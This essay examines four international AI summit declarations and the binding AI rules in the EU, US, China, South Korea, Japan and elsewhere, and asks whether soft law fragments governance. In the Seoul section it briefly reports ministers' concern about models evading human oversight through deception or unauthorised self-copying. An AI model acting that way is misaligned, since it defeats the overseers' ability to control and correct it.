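# Summit Declarations and the Fragmentation of Global AI Governance

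## What the summit declarations say and what they leave to others

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). At each one, a group of governments endorsed a joint text. None of the texts is a treaty, so a government that endorses one and then does nothing breaks no law and cannot be taken to court for it. The signatories also created no body to check on each other. Lawyers call these texts soft law, meaning principles, codes and guides that states or companies accept without legal obligation.

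The binding rules on AI come from outside the summits, chiefly from national legislatures and regional bodies such as the European Union. Smaller groups of governments, such as the G7, have written their own codes. Whether this division of labour fragments AI governance depends partly on what governments put into the summit declarations. Much of the declarations' substance is in the choice of verbs and in short clauses about national law.

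### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to discuss the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, among them the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

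The signatories' promises were more modest than their warning. They use the verb "resolve" four times, each time about cooperation, research or dialogue. They resolve to work together through existing international forums, to intensify that cooperation and bring in more countries, to support a network of scientific research on frontier safety, and to keep a global conversation going. The signatories "encourage" the companies that build the models to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

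The two items on the agenda for frontier risk are a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" here means that each government writes its own policies. The signatories added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They used almost the same wording in an earlier paragraph about sorting AI systems into risk categories, which is where a common rulebook would have to begin.

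Signing did not oblige anyone to regulate AI either. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out that Britain, the host country, set up an institute to monitor AI risks but, unlike the EU, refrained from regulating the development of frontier models.

On the summit's second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met with executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and other developers, and issued a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China and India had endorsed the main declaration but were not part of this smaller group. Diplomats call such cooperation among a few chosen states "minilateral". It has existed alongside the broader process since the first summit.

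### Seoul, May 2024

In Seoul, the same ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer Ministerial Statement. All three texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Mexico and New Zealand are on the ministers' list but were not at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland were at Bletchley but are on neither Seoul list, and the texts contain no explanation. China's absence matters most, because the ministers were writing about frontier models and Chinese companies build some of them.

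The ministers described the dangers in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. They included models that could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe without precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is the closest the Seoul texts come to setting a task with a deadline, though the wording expresses only a "plan" and an "ambition".

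The ministers then left each government to write its own rules, recognising "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". Their safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would share methods and data "as appropriate". In the annex on safety science, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network among "key partners", but did not name the partners or set a date.

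Much of the leaders' declaration refers to other organisations. The leaders promised to engage with the United Nations, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They backed the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 wrote the year before, and noted a set of safety commitments that companies had made for the summit. The leaders did not rank these bodies or say which should give way if two of them disagreed. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Two bodies or sets of rules within it are parallel regimes if they govern the same matter, neither has authority over the other, and nothing else has authority over both.

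The leaders offered "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" in place of a hierarchy. They did not define the phrase, which appears in the third paragraph of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In ordinary use, interoperability is the degree to which compliance with one set of rules counts towards, or is at least compatible with, compliance with another. Governments that call for it have already accepted that there will be several sets of rules, since nobody would need interoperability under a single rulebook.

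### Paris, February 2025

France's AI Action Summit produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Élysée, the French president's office, first counted 58 countries backing it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, gives the total as 61 countries and regional blocs. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

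The UK and the US had largely different reasons for refusing to sign. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and passed over hard questions of national security. According to reports relayed by CSIS, Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* adds that Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Counting missing signatures therefore obscures the fact that one government found too little governance in the text and the other too much. The refusals also suggest that soft law has at least some consequences for signatories, since a government that thought the statement entirely empty would have had little reason to accept the embarrassment of not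 signing.

EU member states attached little legal weight to the summit statement. They approved it by written procedure four days before the summit opened, with every delegation in favour. The Council of the European Union's notice, *End of written procedure* (2025), classifies the text as an "NBI", Council shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

The signatories again left follow-up to other meetings. They took note of work on AI governance in other international forums and said they would "follow up on our commitments" at a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO, the World AI Conference in China and the AI for Good summit. These meetings have different hosts and invitees.

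### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers of the four, but press counts differ. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations, matching the total of 88 that India's public broadcaster gave on 21 February in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that India's IT ministry announced a total of 91 on 24 February 2026. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, omitting the second organisation.

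The ministry's count of 91 is the latest official one with a firm date. An undated list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. The added entry appears to be Colombia, which is missing from a shorter list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

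The United States and the United Kingdom returned as signatories in New Delhi. China also signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not sign. Argentina, Pakistan and South Africa did not sign either. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, even though its delegate repeated at the summit that the United States rejects global governance of AI.

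The text that all these governments endorsed contains little about danger. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not occur. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories wrote of "potential security aspects", "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". They may have limited the content partly to attract more signatories, but India, the host, also wanted a summit about access to AI and economic development. In December 2025 a minister told India's parliament that the meeting was meant to yield recommendations "rather than framing immediate binding regulations", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The wording was also nearly final before the delegates arrived. A draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the adopted text almost word for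 word.

The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each pillar has one or more initiatives, and the signatories carefully chose a verb for each initiative.

| Pillar | Initiative | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it as "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI | "take note of" it as "voluntary" |
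| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize the development of" it as "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it as "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | "take note of" both |
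| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" the principles, "take note of" the playbook |

In diplomatic drafting, to "take note of" a document is to register that it exists, without approving or disapproving of it. To "recognise" something is slightly more favourable but still binds nobody. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text, which has fewer than a thousand words and could not have bound anyone even without it. The drafters evidently worried that some governments would read even a non-binding text as the first step towards a binding one.

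The initiatives are also set out in documents separate from the declaration. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the Charter, the framework for the Trusted AI Commons and several sets of principles alongside the declaration, so a government that endorsed the declaration did not automatically sign the Charter. The Charter promotes affordable access to the basic resources for building AI and supports locally relevant innovation. The Commons is to be a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for trustworthy AI, free for anyone to adapt. It was not ready when governments recognised it, and the OECD still described it as forthcoming, with a deadline of 31 March 2026 for developers to submit tools. Developers submit them through a catalogue the OECD already ran, and the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026) lists this contribution alongside plans to widen participation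 in reporting under the Hiroshima code. New Delhi's main offering on trustworthy AI therefore relies on an older organisation with a different membership.

In the preamble to the New Delhi declaration, the signatories say they will work "to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", and the Charter is likewise to operate "while respecting national laws". Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) presents cooperation and sovereignty as paired aims. The New Delhi signatories asserted sovereignty as a right even when the goal was to understand AI together, whereas governments at Bletchley had predicted only that their approaches to an agreed danger might differ.

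Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Three things that "fragmentation" can mean

In the study of international institutions, fragmentation means that one issue is handled by a patchwork of bodies that differ in scope, membership and often rules. The term isn't necessarily a criticism. But people use it for conditions that cause different problems. To see the differences, suppose a company called Orrin has an AI program that ranks job applicants and sells it in two countries, A and B.

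Both countries have their own AI regulator, and both belong to a regional organisation and a small-group process that run their own reporting schemes. If all of these bodies ask for the same figures on the program's accuracy, Orrin fills in several forms and changes nothing in the product, which is a minor nuisance. A less obvious problem is forum shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants. Governments can do this as easily as companies can.

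Suppose Country A requires an outside audit every year, and Country B requires employers to tell each applicant that a program ranked them. Orrin can do both in both countries and still sell one product. This is divergence, where places have different rules for the same matter but an actor could obey all of them at once. Complying with both rules raises Orrin's costs. Interoperability would lower them, for instance if B accepted A's audit as part of its own evidence. The regulators might go further and claim functional equivalence, meaning that their different rules produce the same protection, but applicants in B, who receive a notice but no audit, could fairly ask for proof of that.

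Finally, suppose A orders Orrin to keep every applicant's file for five years, so that inspectors can look for discrimination, while B orders it to delete the file after thirty days. This is a conflict of rules, meaning that one actor cannot obey both rules, or can do so only by offering different products in different places. Orrin can build a separate version of the program for each market, but that will not help if someone living in B applies for a job in A and both laws cover the same file.

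A long list of AI institutions therefore shows only that many bodies exist. A new treaty organisation would add another body but might remove a conflict.

The signatories of the summit declarations expected divergence, and at Bletchley they said so outright. But the declarations impose no duties, so they cannot themselves conflict with other rules. They could contribute to such conflicts only indirectly, through what governments do or fail to do after signing.

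### What "lead to" can mean

The question of whether summit declarations lead to fragmentation has a second ambiguity, because "lead to" can mean more than one thing. On the strongest reading, the declarations cause fragmentation, and the rules would be less divided without them. That could happen if diplomats put effort into summits that would otherwise have gone into a treaty, or if ministers used a signed declaration as a reason to put off common rules. Showing this would require some idea of what governments would have done without the summits.

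A weaker reading is that the declarations permit fragmentation, because governments could have agreed on something firmer but settled for a text that left each of them free to act as it chose. This reading requires evidence that a firmer text was achievable, though not that the declarations diverted effort. The United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding statement in Paris, which is a reason to doubt that a firmer one was possible.

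Alternatively, the declarations may accompany fragmentation without causing it. Governments that do not want outside limits on their AI policy will write both soft declarations and separate laws for that reason, and they would write the separate laws even without the declarations.

The clause about national circumstances fits all three readings, so its wording can't show which is right, but the dates help a little. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Britain turned away from the EU's approach between 2019 and 2022. The EU published its white paper on AI in February 2020, and the British government published its "pro-innovation" paper in July 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley Park summit. The declarations therefore did not start the divergence, though they may have made it easier to tolerate.

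The claim that summits cause fragmentation is better supported when fragmentation is measured by the number of bodies. The New Delhi summit produced the Trusted AI Commons and the science network, and each adds to that number, whatever its effect on the rules.

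## The national and regional rules that exist beside the declarations

While governments signed the four summit declarations, legislatures and ministries wrote rules that companies must obey. Lawmakers have used three approaches to decide which AI a rule covers. They can regulate by use, with strict requirements for a program that ranks job applicants and none for a spam filter, even if both run on the same model. They can regulate by capability, placing the heaviest duties on developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers often substitute the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They can also regulate by type of service, with one set of rules for companion chatbots and another for image generators.

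The European Union and South Korea combine these approaches, while China has mostly regulated by type of service. U.S. states have tried several approaches, and the federal government is trying to stop some of them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It distinguishes systems, which are products such as chatbots or CV-sorting programs, from models, the underlying AI that many products can share. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt only with levels of risk. Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

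The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break this ban unintentionally by selling a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

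The next level down is high risk. A system can fall into this level because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or is such a product itself. It can also do so because its use appears on a list in the Act that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. The list would cover Orrin's program for ranking job applicants. Its developer would have to manage risks, check the training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. Employers who use the program would have lighter duties.

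Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose it. Developers must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, though they had until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems already on sale. Most other AI systems face no new duties.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models may pose "systemic risks" must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began a year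 later.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for engaging in a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union allows fines of €15 million or 3% for model providers. Small firms pay the lower of the two amounts for breaches involving AI systems.

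Several authorities enforce the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that EU institutions use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned the safety and security of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they offer systems there or if someone in the EU uses the output.

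National enforcement has developed more slowly. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for a Chinese business newspaper, 高 (2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. European standards bodies also missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that these bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to have met the matching legal duty. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, which carries no such presumption.

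These delays led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

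Both dates are fixed, so further delays in the standards will not move them automatically. But the law exempts most systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their developers significantly change the design afterward. If Orrin began selling its program to private employers in the EU in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design, it could keep selling that version without taking on the high-risk duties. Developers therefore have a reason to start selling before the relevant date. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

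The same regulation addresses some overlaps within EU law. Machinery containing AI will mostly follow the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because existing product law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission can therefore apply a legal test of functional equivalence within EU law, but no authority can do so between the EU's rules and those of, say, China.

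### The United States

Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). No federal regulator has general authority over AI, so a company's AI-specific duties, and the penalties for ignoring them, depend largely on state law. California and New York, for example, have laws on frontier developers, and other states have regulated particular uses.

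State rules are unsettled, as Colorado shows. Its 2024 AI Act resembled the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with enforcement by the state's attorney general. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

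The wider dispute is about pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides a state law on the same subject. Supporters of pre-emption in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices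 unfair business practices, voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. His case is strong at least for the president, because an executive order directs federal agencies and does not itself repeal state laws. The administration can still sue, attach conditions to money and apply political pressure, and the pressure may sometimes be enough to stop a bill. In Utah, a Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White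 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the tech industry's request for a veto.

Congress could settle the question by statute, and House members have proposed more than one version. In June 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed it. One signatory, Fiefia, has argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

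The current bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their rules on child protection and on companies that merely use AI.

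In November Trahan proposed turning this limit into a floor, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. If the federal law required an audit every two years and one state required an audit every year, the original version could block the state's rule, while the floor would leave it in place. Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade association, wants a harmonised national standard and warns that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A strict enough federal law might partly satisfy both, since states would have less reason to go further.

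*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without Republican support. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

### China

China has binding rules on AI, but as of January 2026 it had no statute devoted to AI, according to two Chinese lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. Regulators therefore rely on general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and issue separate measures under them for each kind of service. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists measures on recommendation algorithms (in effect from March 2022), on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes (January 2023), and on generative AI (August 2023).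 In March 2026 several regulators added rules on ethics reviews for risky AI work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads on most of the measures.

The generative AI measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio or video. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Even a powerful model is therefore exempt if it is used only inside a laboratory. Providers must keep illegal content out of their services and train their models on lawfully obtained data. Services that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment.

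Regulators softened the penalties before the measures took effect. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) compares the April 2023 draft with the final July text and finds that the drafters deleted the fines and the power to end a service permanently. Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, the authorities first tell the provider to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Fines remain possible under older data and cybersecurity laws.

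China's content labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must attach labels that people can see or hear and put hidden labels in the file's data. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the method. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, expects providers of human-like chatbots to use the same standard for their own labels. The EU's marking duty largely overlaps with these requirements.

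The reach of China's newest measures, on human-like chatbots, depends heavily on how they define a service. The 27 December draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. 贾 and 龙 thought that the phrase "emotional interaction" might need clarification and that the draft could be read to cover services offered from abroad to people in China. The final version is narrower. According to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, it applies to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants, and education and research tools that do not.

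The regulator and four other departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026 (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026), and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, watch for signs of dependency and step in when a user is in extreme distress. They must send a reminder to people who have chatted for more than two hours without a break, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when it launches such a service, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

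Some companies reacted by withdrawing features. Ten days before the deadline, Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling customised human-like agents in their apps Doubao and Qwen. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds a third app, Yuanbao.

Neither the generative AI nor the chatbot measures would cover Orrin's program, which ranks applicants and holds no conversations. China's older rules on recommendation algorithms might apply, since they cover software that sorts and selects information for users. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, has no separate category for companion chatbots, which fall mainly under its transparency duties unless they manipulate people in ways the Act bans.

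### South Korea, with Japan as a contrast

South Korea has a single general statute, usually called the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 after merging several bills, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or build it into products and services, including foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. AI for national defence and security is exempt. The Ministry of Science and ICT is the main regulator.

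Korean lawmakers used all three ways of deciding what to regulate. Their list of "high-impact" uses includes hiring, loan decisions, medical devices and nuclear facilities. Companies in these areas must manage risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain the system's results. Orrin's program would be on this list as well as the EU's. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are using it and label its output. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The government set the threshold for this last duty at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act.

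The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) for failures such as not informing users or ignoring an order to correct a breach. The ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, to give companies time to adjust. The EU and South Korea set many of the same duties for hiring programs, but only the EU's maximum fine would worry a large company. South Korea's duties are already in force, while the EU's will not apply to hiring programs until December 2027.

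Japan chose even lighter regulation. Its parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The law sets up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and directs the government to promote research and use. Companies are to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines. For the rest, Japan relies on voluntary guidelines and existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

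### Two regional texts without legal force

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, published a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and mainly for companies that design or use AI. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centred design. It also recommends that a company decide who inside it is responsible for AI, assess the risks of each system and then choose how closely a human should supervise the system's decisions, and it includes a template for the risk assessment. ASEAN added a companion text on generative AI in January 2025.

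The ASEAN guide leaves member states free to legislate, and they have moved in different directions. Singapore had published a similar voluntary framework in 2019, and the guide borrows much from it. Vietnam chose binding law. Its National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025 that sorts systems by level of risk and took effect on 1 March 2026. A company that follows the guide in both countries still has separate legal duties in Vietnam.

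The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* addresses governments more than companies. The union's Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, endorsed it in July 2024 as a plan for 2025 to 2030. The strategy calls on member states to write national AI strategies, adapt their existing laws and invest in data, computing power and skills, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. It treats weak infrastructure and the lack of African data as problems alongside the dangers of AI.

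Some governments have since published national plans. Egypt released the second edition of its strategy in January 2025, and Kenya published a strategy that March. But Egypt's first edition and a strategy from Mauritius predate the continental text, so a new national plan is weak evidence that a government was following the African Union. Most of these plans are also policy statements that leave binding rules to other laws.

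### The dates side by side

The table lists the instruments by date of adoption and includes the summits in the same chronological order. A law's adoption date is when it received its final vote or signature, and for other texts it is when governments or regulators issued or endorsed them.

| Instrument or summit | Proposed | Adopted | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
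| **Bletchley Park summit** | | **November 2023** | Non-binding |
| ASEAN: guide on AI governance | February 2023 | February 2024 | Voluntary |
| Colorado: AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never; replaced in May 2026 |
| **Seoul summit** | | **May 2024** | Non-binding |
| EU: AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
| African Union: continental strategy | Early 2024 | July 2024 | Non-binding plan for 2025–2030 |
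| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 2024 | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| **Paris summit** | | **February 2025** | Non-binding |
| China: labelling measures | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Japan: AI law | February 2025 | May 2025 | In full from 1 September 2025 |
| US: Executive Order 14365 | | December 2025 | On signature; binds federal agencies |
| Vietnam: AI law | 2025 | December 2025 | 1 March 2026 |
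| **New Delhi summit** | | **February 2026** | Non-binding |
| China: human-like chatbot measures | December 2025 | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| EU: Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| US: FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not adopted | Not in force |

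## The view that weak declarations split AI governance

The EU and South Korea both endorsed the Seoul declaration, but South Korea sets the training-computation threshold for extra duties on powerful models ten times as high as the EU does. On one view, the summits are partly to blame for such differences, because governments accepted vague texts when they needed common rules.

Marília Maciel of Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, made this kind of criticism after the New Delhi summit. According to Diplo's Digital Watch summary, *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Maciel objects that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives, without strong political commitments. Maciel also argues that the summit added new charters, coalitions and platforms to a crowded field while largely ignoring the UN's work on AI, and considers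 the declaration's cautious wording a retreat from "even modest collective ambition".

Before the Paris summit, Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, made a broader argument in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024). Csernatoni describes the summits as "pageantry" and worries that symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules. Where nobody enforces the norms, companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow". Csernatoni wants the summits to launch binding treaties.

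Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today, that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Kak's main worry is the industry's influence. At Bletchley Park, Kak had complained of "a complete industry capture of this conversation", according to the AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*. The institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay Kak co-wrote a month before New Delhi, places the most promising fights against the industry at the national and local level. Winning those fights could produce stronger laws that differ more from country to country, so Kak's criticism better supports the claim that the declarations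 are weak than the claim that they split AI governance.

### From a vague text to separate regimes

These complaints form a longer argument, which is easiest to follow with Orrin, the imaginary company whose program ranks job applicants. Suppose countries A and B both want to sign a declaration about AI in hiring but disagree about audits. The drafters therefore write only that such programs should be "trustworthy", and both countries sign.

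Officials in each country then have to decide what "trustworthy" means. Country A's regulator requires an outside audit for any program that ranks more than 1,000 people a year. Country B's requires a notice to every applicant, no matter how few people the program ranks. A sets up an office to license auditors, B trains inspectors to check notices, and Orrin builds software for both. Five years later, a common rule would make some of this work useless, and the people who did it would object.

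Ministers in both countries can tell voters that they have already agreed on trustworthy hiring, which makes a difficult negotiation over audits seem less urgent. The next summit's host wants an achievement of its own, so it launches a platform for sharing good hiring practices, even though the previous year's platform is still open.

If governments behave like this, a declaration that looks like a step towards common rules makes them harder to reach.

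### Buying signatures with vague words

The Indian hosts delayed the New Delhi text by a day to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," said the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* reports that he had more than 70 by then and hoped to pass 80. But the wording had barely changed since the draft of 10 February, so the hosts did not use the extra day to weaken it. If they made the text vaguer to win support, they did so earlier.

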